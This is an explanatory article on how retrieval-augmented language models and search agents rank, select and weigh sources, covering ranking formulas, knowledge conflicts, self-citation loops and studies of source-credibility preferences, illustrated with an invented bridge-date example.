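# Why retrieval-augmented language models trust repetition and apparent citation, and how source credibility is weighed

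## How a retrieval-augmented model reaches an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents that a search system has fetched. AI search engines, chat assistants with web access and "deep research" products that write long reports all use RAG. Without retrieval, a model can draw only on its training, which goes out of date and is hard for a reader to check. Retrieval supplies newer text and gives the reader pages to inspect, but it also brings in those pages' mistakes. The pages often disagree, and the answer then depends on which ones the model follows. Researchers have studied several factors that can affect this choice, including the identity of a source, the references inside a document and the number of documents that repeat a claim.

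In an invented case, someone asks when the bridge in the town of Tarnholt opened. The town archive's page gives 1911, but three websites give 1921. All three copied the date from one blog, which cites a book that nobody has checked.

### From the question to the answer

Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*, describe a retrieval-augmented model as a pair of functions. A retriever builds a searchable index of a document collection and selects text z that is relevant to an input x. The language model computes its output from x and z, y = f(x, z), whereas a model without retrieval computes y = f(x).

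For the bridge, the system first needs a query, which may be the user's own words or a rewording such as "Tarnholt bridge opening date". The search compares the query with the index and scores each candidate page for relevance, or how well it matches the query, regardless of whether the page is true. The scoring formulas range from counting shared words to comparing numerical representations of meaning. The system sorts the pages by score, keeps the top few and pastes them into the context, which is all the text the model has to work from when it answers. The model then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Finally, the system attaches citations.

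Selection can happen more than once. According to the documentation of Anthropic's *web search tool*, recent versions let its model, Claude, write and run code that filters the search results before they reach the context. If the archive's page is dropped at either stage, the model answers from three pages that all give 1921, and it can recover 1911 only by searching again.

The name RAG comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of at most 100 words and joined a retriever to BART, a text generator with about 400 million parameters. The retriever turned the question and each passage into vectors and gave a passage z a probability p(z | x) that rose with the match between the two. In one version of the system, the generator read the question together with one passage at a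 time, and the system added up the results over the top k passages:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the four bridge pages match the query equally well, so each has a weight of 0.25, and that the generator gives a probability of 0.9 to the year on the page it is reading and 0.05 to the other year. Then 1921 gets a probability of 3 × 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.05, or about 0.69, and 1911 gets about 0.26. The formula has no separate term for who wrote a page or whether its author copied it. A generator could in principle learn to detect signs of this in a passage's text, but the training did little to encourage this. Lewis and colleagues trained on question-answer pairs, with no direct signal about which document to retrieve, and every passage came from the same encyclopedia.

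Later systems mostly do not use this sum. Asai and colleagues describe a shift towards putting the retrieved text into the prompt of an existing model, with no further training. The model then processes all the passages together, and how much each one affects the answer depends on what the model learned in training. There is no longer a formula that shows whether three copies of a page count three times as much as one, so finding out takes an experiment.

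### Search agents

A search agent is a model that runs its own searches, reads the results over several steps and then writes an answer or a report. Commercial search agents differ in speed and citation style, but *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), an overview of AI systems for research, finds that they are converging on one design, in which the agent plans, retrieves, reads, updates and synthesizes.

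*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the loop to three actions. The agent can search, which returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, web address and short snippet; fetch, which returns the full text of one page; or stop and answer. It chooses each action based on the question and everything it has done and seen so far.

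In the bridge example, an agent first sees the four pages as snippets, three of which may say little more than "opened in 1921". It sees the reference to the book only if it opens a page that mentions it, and can detect the copying only if it compares the pages or follows a link back to the blog. Unlike a single-pass system, a search agent can look for the origin of a claim, but it may not do so. Yu and colleagues identified typical failures in the step-by-step records of agents built on models such as GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Some agents relied on snippets and never opened the source. Others overlooked a contradiction between sources and relied on whichever source appeared early or prominently, or filled gaps in the evidence with what the model had learned in training.

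More searching does not reliably bring more evidence. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ITER*, analysed 26,482 recorded runs of Tongyi-DeepResearch, a search agent from Alibaba, in which each search returned ten documents. On average, 7.6 of the ten were new in the second search, 6.6 in the third, and only 3.9 from the eighth onward. Of the documents that the agent had already opened, 54.9% turned up again in a later search, and 70.1% of these reappearances were in the top three places. The same page can therefore enter an agent's context several times, each time appearing to be a new result.

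Part of the reason is that agents repeat themselves. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) compared their queries with those of human searchers and found that agents more often reissued an earlier query. The largest record of this behaviour comes from DeepResearchGym, a research search service open to outside agents. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) sorted 14.44 million requests from the service's 2025 logs into 3.97 million sessions. Nearly half of the sessions had only one query, and about 90% of the rest ended within ten. In sessions that sought a fact, as the bridge question does, about a third of all steps were near-duplicates of the previous query, and the share rose to 43% by the ninth step. These near-duplicates returned mostly the same documents.

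On average, 54% of the words an agent added to its previous query had already appeared in results returned earlier in the session. The figure was 78% when the new query narrowed the old one. An agent that has just seen "1921" in three snippets might well search next for "Tarnholt bridge 1921", and that query favours pages with that year. The logs cannot prove that this happens. As Ning and colleagues stress, they do not record which model sent a query, what it read or whether its final answer was right, and a shared word may be a coincidence.

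### Parametric knowledge and knowledge conflict

The model also draws on parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and can state without any documents. The name refers to the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The first RAG experiments showed that both this knowledge and the retrieved documents contribute to answers. Lewis and colleagues asked their system about 82 political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018, using a Wikipedia index from each year. With the 2016 index, it named 70% of the 2016 office-holders correctly, and with the 2018 index, it named 68% of the 2018 office-holders correctly. When the index and year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%, so these answers depended almost entirely on the documents. But on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the system answered 11.8% correctly in cases where no retrieved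 document contained the answer.

The system can draw on both retrieved text and its parameters within one sentence. When it wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, it relied heavily on one passage to begin the title *The Sun Also Rises*, then relied on it less after the title's first word. BART alone, given only "The Sun", completed the title from its parameters.

Researchers call a disagreement among these sources a knowledge conflict. The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) defines two kinds that matter for retrieval. A context-memory conflict is between the context and the model's parametric knowledge, typically because the world has changed since training or because someone has planted false information in the documents. An inter-context conflict is between one piece of the context and another. A third kind, intra-memory conflict, arises when a model answers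 the same question differently depending on how it is phrased. *Trends in Integration of Knowledge and Large Language Models* (2023) calls the first two "internal" and "external" conflict. The threefold division remains in use. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to clashes between an agent's stored memory and its procedural skills, which it classes as inter-context conflict because both reach the model as part of the prompt.

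The dispute between 1911 and 1921 is an inter-context conflict. It would also be a context-memory conflict if the bridge were real and the blog had been in the training data, because the model would then already be biased towards 1921 before processing the four pages. Xie et al. (2024), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that models readily accept coherent and convincing outside evidence that contradicts their parametric knowledge. But when the evidence was mixed, the models strongly favoured the part that agreed with what they had learned.

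Testing how a model weighs sources therefore requires keeping its parametric knowledge from affecting its answers. One method is to invent facts, as in the Tarnholt example, and another is to screen real ones. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) kept only questions that concerned facts newer than the model's training data and that the model answered wrongly without documents. On average, 23.8% of the questions remained.

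### What it means for a model to trust a source

Saying that a language model "trusts" a source is shorthand for one of three things an experimenter can observe. It does not imply that the model has beliefs.

The most sensitive is a shift in answer probability. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, built 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, places and things. The two tables in a pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. They showed each pair to a model, asked for the detail and offered the two values as options A and B. Rather than let the model write an answer, they read off the probability it gave to each letter, because earlier work had found free text a poor guide to a model's preferences. Then they repeated the question with a source named above each table. The preference for the source of table A is

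SP = P(A | C′) − P(A | C)

where C is the context without source names and C′ the same context with them. If a model gives 1911 a probability of 0.30 when the pages have no names, and 0.45 when one of them carries the name of the town archive and the other that of an unknown website, the preference is 0.15 in favour of the archive. The experimenters also ran every pair in both orders, since models tend to favour an option for its position alone.

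Forcing a model to choose between two values might create preferences that would disappear if it could decline to answer. Schuster and colleagues checked this by adding a third option, "Can't be answered". Most models still put most of their probability on one of the two values, although nothing in the tables showed which was correct, and the preferences between types of source persisted. The probability given to the third option varied widely. Without source names, it averaged 59.4% for Qwen2.5 32B and 0.2% for OLMo-2 32B. All 13 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and inspect them, and were older and smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

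The second measure, adoption, records which claim the finished answer asserts. It requires no access to probabilities, so it works for commercial products and search agents, and it is closer to what a user sees. It is also coarser. In the example above, adding the archive's name raised the probability of 1911 by 0.15 but left 1921 likelier, so a system that always gives the likelier option would say 1921 with or without the name. A written answer can also give both dates or neither, which a two-way count can't record.

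The third measure is the choice of a source to cite. According to a documentation page for Anthropic's *web search tool*, a citation in that system contains the page's address and title, a reference code and up to 150 characters of the cited text. A citation records which passage the system attached to a statement, but does not establish that the passage produced the statement. If a model states a correct date from parametric knowledge, as the 2020 system sometimes did when no retrieved document held the answer, any page cited for it did not supply the date. A model might also take 1921 from the agreement of three websites and cite just one of them, and the reader would not see that the agreement had led to the answer.

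A fourth method is to ask the model directly which source is more credible, which measures something different from the other three. Schuster and colleagues asked their 13 models about 15 contrasts between sources, giving 195 cases. In 139 cases, the stated preference went in the same direction as the model's behaviour and was significantly stronger. In 38, it went significantly in the opposite direction. A model's stated preference is therefore weak evidence of how it will treat sources when they conflict.

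### Three questions about the bridge

A careful reader of the four Tarnholt pages would check the source of each date. An archive that keeps the town's records is more likely to be right than a website of unknown origin, though archives make mistakes too. A model can respond to this difference only if its context includes some sign of it, such as a name or a web address.

The person would also ask what each page cites. The blog names a book, and the three websites may have copied the reference along with the date. Until someone checks the book, this is only an apparent citation, meaning one that looks like support but may not be. The book might not exist, or might describe another bridge. It might also be right, in which case the archive's page is wrong.

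The number of separate reports also matters. The search returned four pages, three of them for 1921, but those three all trace back to one blog, so there is only one separate report for each date. Even that count assumes that the book and the archive's page drew on different sources. If the book took its date from the town's records and misprinted a digit, there was only one original report, and it gave 1911.

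## How retrieval systems rank and select sources

A search for the Tarnholt bridge may start from millions of pages, of which the model will get perhaps ten. Most systems narrow the pages down in stages. One or two fast methods score the whole collection, a merging step combines their lists, a slower and more exact method rescores the best hundred or so, and the system passes the top few to the model. By default, every stage measures relevance. A source's reputation affects the result only if the designers add a signal for it or the ranking method happens to learn one in training.

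### Keyword scoring

The usual keyword formula is BM25 (the letters stand for "best matching"), which grew out of work by Stephen Robertson, Karen Spärck Jones and others in the 1970s and 1980s. It adds up a score for each query word q that occurs in a document D:

BM25(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) · f(q, D) · (k₁ + 1) / [f(q, D) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |D| / L)]

Here f(q, D) is the number of times the word occurs in the document, |D| is the document's length in words, and L is the average length in the collection. The constants k₁ and b are often set to 1.2 and 0.75. IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight:

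IDF(q) = ln[1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)]

where n of the N documents contain the word. In a collection of a million pages, a word like "Tarnholt" that occurs in ten of them has an IDF of about 11.5, and a word like "bridge" that occurs in 50,000 has one of about 3. Repeating a word helps, but less each time. In a document of average length, ten occurrences are worth about twice as much as one, and no number of occurrences is worth more than 2.2 times as much.

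The formula doesn't take into account whether a page is accurate or who wrote it. Neither 1911 nor 1921 is in the query "Tarnholt bridge opening date", so the score depends on each page's wording and not on which date it gives. If the archive's page describes when "the crossing first carried traffic", it matches fewer query words than a website with the heading "Tarnholt bridge: opening date".

The wording of a query can also affect whether human-written or model-written documents rank higher. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) found that keyword methods tended to rank model-written documents higher when a language model had rephrased the query. This is the usual case for search agents, because they write their own queries.

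### Embedding similarity

Embedding retrieval, also called dense retrieval, can match "first carried traffic" with "opening". As in the first RAG system, a neural network turns the query q and each passage d into vectors (embeddings), and the score is their inner product:

s(q, d) = ⟨h_q(q), h_d(d)⟩

The system computes the passage vectors in advance, so each search only has to compute a vector for the query. Two sentences that differ only in a year will usually have very similar vectors, and the score doesn't measure which year is right.

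What the score rewards depends on training. Many retrievers learn from MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of search queries with passages that people marked as relevant. In the usual method, contrastive training, the network adjusts its vectors to reduce

−log[exp s(q, d⁺) / Σ exp s(q, d)]

where d⁺ is the marked passage and the sum runs over that passage and a set of others. Any feature that separates marked passages from the rest can lower this number, including features that have nothing to do with answering the question.

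Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, measured how several features of a document affect its retrieval score. They turned facts from Wikipedia articles into questions and, for each test, built 250 pairs of documents that differed in one respect. Retrievers gave higher scores to documents that were shorter, had the answer at the start, used exactly the same form of a name as the query, or mentioned the name more often. Fayyaz and colleagues call this last effect "repetition bias", but it concerns a name repeated within one document, not a claim that several documents share.

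They then combined the features in pairs of documents. In one pair, for a question about who published a video game, the first document gave the game's name twice and added a sentence about its reviews, without naming the publisher. The second gave the answer in one sentence, with four sentences on an unrelated subject before it and four after. Eight retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of pairs. ReasonIR-8B did best, at 8.0%, followed at 7.6% by ColBERT, which compares texts token by token instead of reducing each to a single vector.

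When Fayyaz and colleagues added a false answer to the first document, five of the six retrievers they tested always ranked it above the true document, and the sixth did so in 98.8% of pairs. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of questions correctly when given the true document, but its accuracy with the false one was 34% lower than with no document.

These figures show how badly retrievers can fail, but not how often they do. Few real pages surround their one useful sentence with text about a different subject. Still, a long archive page on the history of Tarnholt that discusses the bridge in its ninth paragraph has some of the same disadvantages when competing with a short page about the bridge. Systems often split long pages into chunks and score each one separately, which should reduce the problem.

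### Retrievers and model-written text

In 2024, Dai and colleagues reported that embedding retrievers ranked text written by language models above human text with the same meaning, and named the effect "source bias". Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the finding and then asked where it came from. They used two datasets, SciFact and NQ320K, in which every human passage has a counterpart that the model Llama 2 had rewritten. They put both versions into one collection and compared the rankings with

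Relative Δ = (NDCG_human − NDCG_LLM) / (NDCG_human + NDCG_LLM) × 100%

NDCG is a standard measure that is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the list. A negative Δ means the model-written versions ranked higher.

When only the top result is counted, the retriever Contriever scored −25.5 on SciFact and −22.6 on NQ320K, where negative scores mean it favoured machine-written text over human text. Like the other three retrievers in the reproduction, it had been trained on MS MARCO. Before that training, Contriever scored +19.9 and +17.7, clearly favouring human text, so the bias is not built into embedding retrieval.

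Xion and Nejdl conclude that training on MS MARCO "consistently" shifts rankings towards model-written text, which overstates their results. After the training, rankings favoured model-written text at the top position in seven of eight combinations of retriever and dataset. But in three of the eight, rankings had favoured it more strongly before the training, and one of those three ended at +7.4, which favours human-written text.

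*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) supports the general pattern with a larger test of 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured model-written passages in all 70 of their results, 61 of them statistically significant. The other eight had mixed results. When Huang and colleagues trained three of these eight on MS MARCO, 34 of 42 results moved towards model-written text. The preference persisted when they made the model-written passages longer than the human ones, so it did not depend on length.

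The cause of the bias is less certain. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributed it to low perplexity, meaning that the text is easy for a language model to predict. Huang and colleagues found that passages marked as relevant in MS MARCO have lower perplexity than the rest, as model-written passages do, so a retriever could learn from the labels to favor low perplexity. But across about 57.6 million query-document pairs, the correlation between perplexity and score was at most 0.033 in magnitude. Xion and Nejdl measured how often a retriever gave the higher score to the version it found more predictable. For Contriever on SciFact, this happened only 42.2% of the time, less often than chance. Perplexity alone explains little of the bias, and other features of style probably matter too.

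In these tests, both versions of a passage make the same claims, so neither is more accurate. In the bridge example, a model's rewrite of the blog, posted on another website, might outrank the original with the same wrong date.

### Merging lists and reranking

Keyword and embedding scores are on different scales, so a system that uses both needs a way to combine them. A common one is reciprocal rank fusion, from Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*. It ignores the scores and uses only each document's position in each list:

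RRF(d) = Σ 1 / (k + rank(d))

The sum runs over the lists, and k is usually 60. In tests on standard search collections, Cormack and colleagues found that the merged list was consistently better than any single system's.

Suppose the keyword method ranks the archive first and the three copies (A, B and C) second to fourth, while the embedding method ranks A, B and C first to third and the archive fourth. Copy A scores 1/62 + 1/61, or 0.03252. The archive scores 1/61 + 1/64, or 0.03202, just ahead of copy B with 0.03200, because the keyword method ranked it first. The formula gives higher scores to pages that the ranking methods agree on, regardless of whether other sources support them. If a search agent merged the results of several near-identical queries this way, a page that appeared in every list would score higher with each one, even though the extra lists added no new information about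 it.

The next stage is usually a cross-encoder, a network that processes the query and the document together as one text and produces a single score:

s(q, d) = w · h([q; d])

where h([q; d]) is the network's vector for the joined text and w is a set of learned weights. An embedding model has to summarize a page before anyone has asked a question. A cross-encoder can compare the question with each sentence, and so might distinguish the opening of the bridge from the opening of the café beside it. The price is a separate run of the network for every document, which is why systems apply it only to a shortlist.

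Reranking is the first of these stages at which a source's name could easily affect the score, if the name is part of the text. But relevance labels give a reranker little training signal about which names are reliable. A developer can supply other labels, or instruct a language model to prefer official records when reranking. Without such a step, improving the reranker makes it better at finding pages that address the question, whether or not they are accurate.

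### The cut to the top k

Suppose a reranker scores three copies of the same text at 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80, and an archive that gives a different date at 0.74. A system that keeps the top three drops the archive, leaving no sign that the date is disputed. The archive may have scored lower only because the copies put the date in the first line.

One remedy is older than the problem. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which picks documents one at a time and lowers the score of any that resemble those already picked. At each step it takes the document with the highest value of

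λ · Sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) · max Sim(d, d′)

where d′ ranges over the documents chosen so far and λ sets the balance between relevance and novelty. With λ = 0.5, the first pick is the copy with 0.82. Let the copies have a similarity of 0.97 to one another and the archive 0.40 to a copy. The candidates for second place are then:

| Candidate | Relevance part | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second copy | 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.405 | 0.5 × 0.97 = 0.485 | −0.08 |
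| Third copy | 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.400 | 0.5 × 0.97 = 0.485 | −0.085 |
| Archive | 0.5 × 0.74 = 0.370 | 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.200 | 0.17 |

The archive becomes the second pick, as it would with these numbers for any λ below about 0.89. The third pick is another copy, so the model still gets two pages supporting 1921 and one supporting 1911.

MMR helps here because the copies are nearly word for word the same. If each site had reworded the blog, all three might have been different enough to get through, and detecting the copies would take other methods. MMR also gives no extra weight to the archive as a source. It would have promoted a page claiming that the bridge opened in 1750 just as readily, and it can exclude a second, independent source that happens to use similar words.

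### Links as a measure of standing

Web search engines have a signal that the stages above lack, which is who links to whom. The best-known formula is PageRank, which Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, published in 1998. The PageRank of a page p is

PR(p) = (1 − α) / N + α · Σ PR(q) / out(q)

where the sum runs over the pages q that link to p, out(q) is the number of links on q, N is the number of pages, and α is usually 0.85. It equals the share of time that a reader would spend on p if they followed links at random and, 15% of the time, jumped to a random page instead. A link from a page with high PageRank is worth more, and a page divides its influence among all its links.

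Page and Brin took the idea from academic citation, where a much-cited paper has probably mattered to other researchers. As with citations, a link counts the same whether someone added it to criticize, to advertise or to give credit. A link also points to a page rather than a claim, so people may have linked to the town archive for old photographs that have no bearing on when the bridge opened.

Copying can raise PageRank too. Suppose each of the three websites has a PageRank of 10 (in millionths) and ten links, one of which credits the blog. Together they pass 0.85 × 3 × 10/10, or 2.55, to the blog. A national museum with a PageRank of 200 and a hundred links, one of them to the archive, passes it 0.85 × 200/100, or 1.7. The blog receives more than the archive because three sites copied its date and linked to it as their source.

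PageRank is still some evidence of a source's credibility, because well-connected sites are less likely to link to obscure or fraudulent ones. If a retrieval system uses a web search engine, links affect its results to the extent that they affect the engine's ranking. A company's own files usually don't link to each other, so a system that searches them usually can't use PageRank.

### When a system retrieves its own answers

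People now publish articles written with language models, and search tools can retrieve those articles for the same models. Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this loop in *RAG Collapse*. They started with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews (the generated summaries above Google's search results) had cited for a question. A model answered the question ten times from these pages and turned an answer into an online article, which then joined or replaced the original pages for the next round.

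One question was about the best current streamers on Twitch, a video platform. At first, GPT-5.2's ten answers named different people. After five rounds, every streamer appeared either in all ten answers or in none. One streamer who was originally in half the answers was now in all of them, and another who had often appeared at first was now in none.

Druck and Smith call this collapse. A question that compares named things has collapsed when all ten answers list the same ones, and any other question has collapsed when the answers in every sampled pair paraphrase each other. Collapse occurred by the end of 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%), which used versions of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the most realistic design, where new articles had to compete with the original pages in a search, the share of collapsed questions rose from 7% to 74% on the largest question set (742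 comparisons). No collapse occurred without model-written additions.

In one design, replacing one original page with the model's own article raised the share of comparison questions that had collapsed from about 3% to 22.8%. Replacing every page raised it only to 28.7%. At this point, the model cited its own article 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for original pages that a detector classed as AI-generated and 7.4% for human-written ones.

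The quality of the new articles seems to explain only part of the gap. A model had written each one to answer exactly the question asked, so Druck and Smith had GPT-5.2 score the pages on eight qualities and then compared only those with full marks for directness, organization and relevance. The gap narrowed but remained, at 38.2% against 13.3%. They take this as a sign of self-preference, though they note that the model might favour either the content or the style. The model may instead cite these articles because each one, being built from an answer, summarizes all the other pages and so can support several points at once. Testing whether a model also over-cites articles by a different model would help to decide between these explanations, but Druck and Smith have not yet done this.

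They do not claim that collapse is happening in live products. Their simulated web gained no new human writing, and live products may already filter out such articles. They also left out factual questions, for which identical answers are desirable. The question about the bridge is factual, and the danger there would be different. An article based on the answer "1921" would become a fourth copy, and the model might be especially likely to cite it.

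Some of the conditions for the loop exist. The same detector classified 38.9% of the pages that ChatGPT cited for Druck and Smith's questions in January 2026 as wholly or partly AI-generated, and 42.7% in June. Druck and Smith work for Graphite Growth, a marketing-analytics business, and their questions lean towards product comparisons, where such pages are common. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found some sites in AI search results where every cited page it could check appeared to be AI-generated, including one site with 62 such pages. On Reddit, the share of cited pages that appeared to be AI-generated was 12%.

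### Which sites AI search products cite

Audits of finished products show the combined effect of all these stages. They count displayed citations, but *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cautions that these are not a complete record of what a system retrieved.

AI search often cites sources that are not on the first page of ordinary results. *User First Intelligence* (2026) reports that, across 55,393 queries, nearly 30% of the domains that Google's AI Overviews cited were absent from the first page of results shown with them. It also describes a comparison of Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini on 11,500 queries, in which two systems shared, on average, less than a fifth of their combined sources.

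*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined 7,583 overviews with 61,212 cited web addresses and found that the cited domains had higher credibility scores than those in the accompanying first-page search results. The comparison excludes domains without a score, which were mostly social platforms and companies' own sites. A credible domain can also host a page with false claims, so the finding does not establish that the cited claims were more accurate.

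How concentrated citations appear depends on the measure. In the same audit, the ten most-cited sites received 29.7% of citations, while 42.9% went to sites outside the top hundred. *Synthetic Sources?* found that the top 25 domains received between 28% and 32% of citations from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and 16% from Copilot. Among the systems in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), the top 200 domains received 32.6%. A few sites have great influence, but most answers also draw on little-known pages, which may be the only sources on an obscure subject such as a small town's bridge.

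Some AI search products cite their parent company's sites much more often than other products do. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that Baidu's Wenxin gave Baidu's sites 24.4% of its citations, 13.7 times the share those sites got from other products. For ByteDance's Doubao the figure was 25.9%, or 13.5 times, and for Tencent's Yuanbao it was 14.2%, or 6.3 times. This may be deliberate, or the companies' search indexes may cover their own sites best.

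Anthropic's documentation describes a filtering step, but that step is not a rule for preferring one source to another. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* notes that publishers could keep their pages out of the overviews with the same settings that restrict ordinary search. Neither the filtering step nor these settings explain why a system would choose a blog over an archive.

The findings of an audit of one version of a system may not apply to another. *Sources of Truth* (2026) put mental-health questions to consumer products and to related models through their APIs, the interfaces developers use. ChatGPT cited 641 domains in English alone. The API model gpt-5.4-mini cited 31 in the whole audit, and it searched the web for only about half the requests. Google's product and API model cited similar numbers of English domains, 468 and 457. Researchers who test a model through an API with default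 settings may therefore be studying a different selection of sources from the one the public sees.

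## Which sources language models believe

The retrieval system sorts the Tarnholt pages mainly by relevance before they reach the model. The context may also show each page's publisher, through an outlet's name or a web address, and this can affect which date the model gives. To measure the effect, researchers keep a document's text the same and change only the source attached to it.

### What credibility is

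Source credibility is the extent to which a claim's origin is, or seems to be, a reason to believe it. Psychologists studied it in people long before anyone studied it in language models. An early example is Hovland and Weiss's *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951). According to Schuster and colleagues, its American participants found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

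*The Elements of Computer Credibility* (Fogg and Tseng, 1999) distinguishes several grounds for judging credibility. Presumed credibility comes from general assumptions about a kind of source, for example that town archives keep careful records. Reputed credibility comes from what third parties report, such as a historian's recommendation of a particular archive.

Credibility differs from accuracy, which is how often a source is right. A retired engineer's blog about local bridges might contain no mistakes but give a stranger no reason to believe that. Popularity is only the size of a source's audience. Institutional standing, such as a government's backing, is a better reason to believe a source, if the institution had access to the facts and no motive to mislead. The plausibility of a message is separate from the credibility of its source. If the Tarnholt bridge is made of steel, an opening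 date of 1750 is hard to believe no matter who gives it.

### An experiment with invented sources

If a model favours the BBC over an unknown website, the reason could be the BBC's reputation for accuracy, its perceived politics or how often its name appeared in the training data. Schuster and colleagues therefore invented their sources as well as their facts.

They built their pairs of conflicting tables from 373 fictional entities. To make a conflict, they shifted a number by up to 20% or an exact date by up to a year, or replaced a profession with another that suited the person's education. With no source named, the 13 models chose the altered values between 48.7% and 53.6% of the time, so the changes had not made the claims noticeably less plausible.

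They then created four types of source. They named newspapers by combining common American titles, such as "The Herald", with fictional place names. Government sources were agencies that might hold the information, such as a civil registry for a date of birth. The last two types were individuals, identified either by an ordinary first and last name or by a social media username made of random words and digits, such as "@GrantedMortal7505".

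The source preference for one pair, as defined earlier, is the change in an answer's probability when the names are added. For two types of source X and Y, Schuster and colleagues averaged this change over the whole set of prompts D, with a source of type X above the table that supports answer A and one of type Y above the other:

SP(X, Y) = (1 / |D|) Σ [P(A | C′) − P(A | C)]

Suppose a model tends to favour whichever table comes first. Adding the names raises the probability of 1911 from 0.60 to 0.70 when the archive's table is first, and from 0.36 to 0.52 when it is second. The increases are 0.10 and 0.16, so the average preference for the archive is 13 percentage points. The advantage of coming first is present with and without the names, so subtracting the probabilities removes most of it.

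All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available", even when the source was a random username. When both tables had sources, the models as a group ranked governments first, then newspapers, then individuals. Eleven of the 13 ranked both governments and newspapers above both types of individual. Agreement between the models' rankings averaged 0.74 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). No model had a circular preference, such as favouring newspapers over people, people over governments and governments over newspapers.

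The overall ranking stayed the same when Schuster and colleagues reworded the instruction, removed its mention of sources and changed the answer labels. The preference for named over unnamed sources was less stable. When they left the unnamed table's header blank instead of writing "No source available", nearly all models still favoured institutions, but less strongly, and the effect of naming an individual varied from model to model. The phrase itself may have counted against a table in a way that a blank header did not.

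A model can also rank sources consistently while preferring one only slightly over another. In Gemma-3 4B, one of the smallest models, a government source had an advantage of 29.6 points over no source but only 3.4 points over a social media user. Repeating the less credible source's table was enough to reverse the ranking.

### Popularity and personal traits

Schuster and colleagues next compared sources of the same type that differed in popularity. They assigned newspapers a circulation of either at most 5,000 or at least 25,000, and social media users either fewer than 100 followers or at least 1,000. All the models tended to favour the more popular source. The preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an "Article ID", which suggests the models weren't simply drawn to large numbers.

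Popularity is only a weak reason to believe a source here. A newspaper with many readers may have more staff to check its facts and more readers to complain about mistakes, but a large social media following is little evidence that someone knows when a stranger was born.

Personal traits had much weaker effects. Most models slightly favoured people with academic titles, women over men, and older people over younger ones. They also slightly favoured newspapers from the same place as the subject of the question. Human studies have also found that academic titles increase credibility, but that people tend to consider men more credible than women, so the models do not simply reproduce human prejudice about gender. The weak effect of titles seems reasonable in this experiment, since a doctorate would not help someone know where a fictional company has its headquarters.

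Most models seldom abstained when given the option, and adding names did not consistently make them abstain less. Names raised the probability of abstaining from 29.8% to 40.2% in Qwen2.5 72B but lowered it from 20.0% to 9.5% in Gemma-3 27B.

In all these tests, the models chose between labelled options without reasoning step by step. Models that reason about the conflict before answering might weigh the same names differently.

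### Stated preferences and actual choices

Asking a model which source it considers credible is much easier than testing its behaviour, but in the comparison by Schuster and colleagues described earlier, the answer sometimes contradicted that behaviour. Gemma-3 27B and Llama-3.1 70B, for example, favoured younger people over older ones when resolving conflicts between sources, but favoured older people when asked directly.

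The models also agreed more with each other when questioned directly, with Kendall's W rising from 0.59 to 0.77. They may all have learned the same conventional views about who is credible from similar training text. When sources actually conflict, those views are only one influence on the answer, alongside everything else in the prompt.

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found a similar gap for real sources. They tested 12 models, including GPT-4.1-Mini and several small open-weight ones, on news outlets, academic venues and online shops. In the direct test, they asked the model which of two outlets had higher journalistic standards. In the indirect test, they gave it two stories with the same meaning, attributed to different outlets, and asked which story had higher standards. How closely the two resulting rankings matched varied widely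 across models and types of source. GPT-4.1-Mini appeared to favour accounts with fewer followers in the direct test, but gave more weight to high follower counts in the indirect one.

That makes studies that ask models to rate news sites harder to interpret. Yang and Menczer (2025), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models*, had models rate the credibility of sites in isolation, as Khan and colleagues describe. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) compares models' assessments of 2,302 news outlets with those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, two organizations that rate the reliability of news sites. Such comparisons can show whether a model has learned an outlet's reputation, but not whether that reputation will affect its answer when two articles disagree.

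### Real outlets and journals

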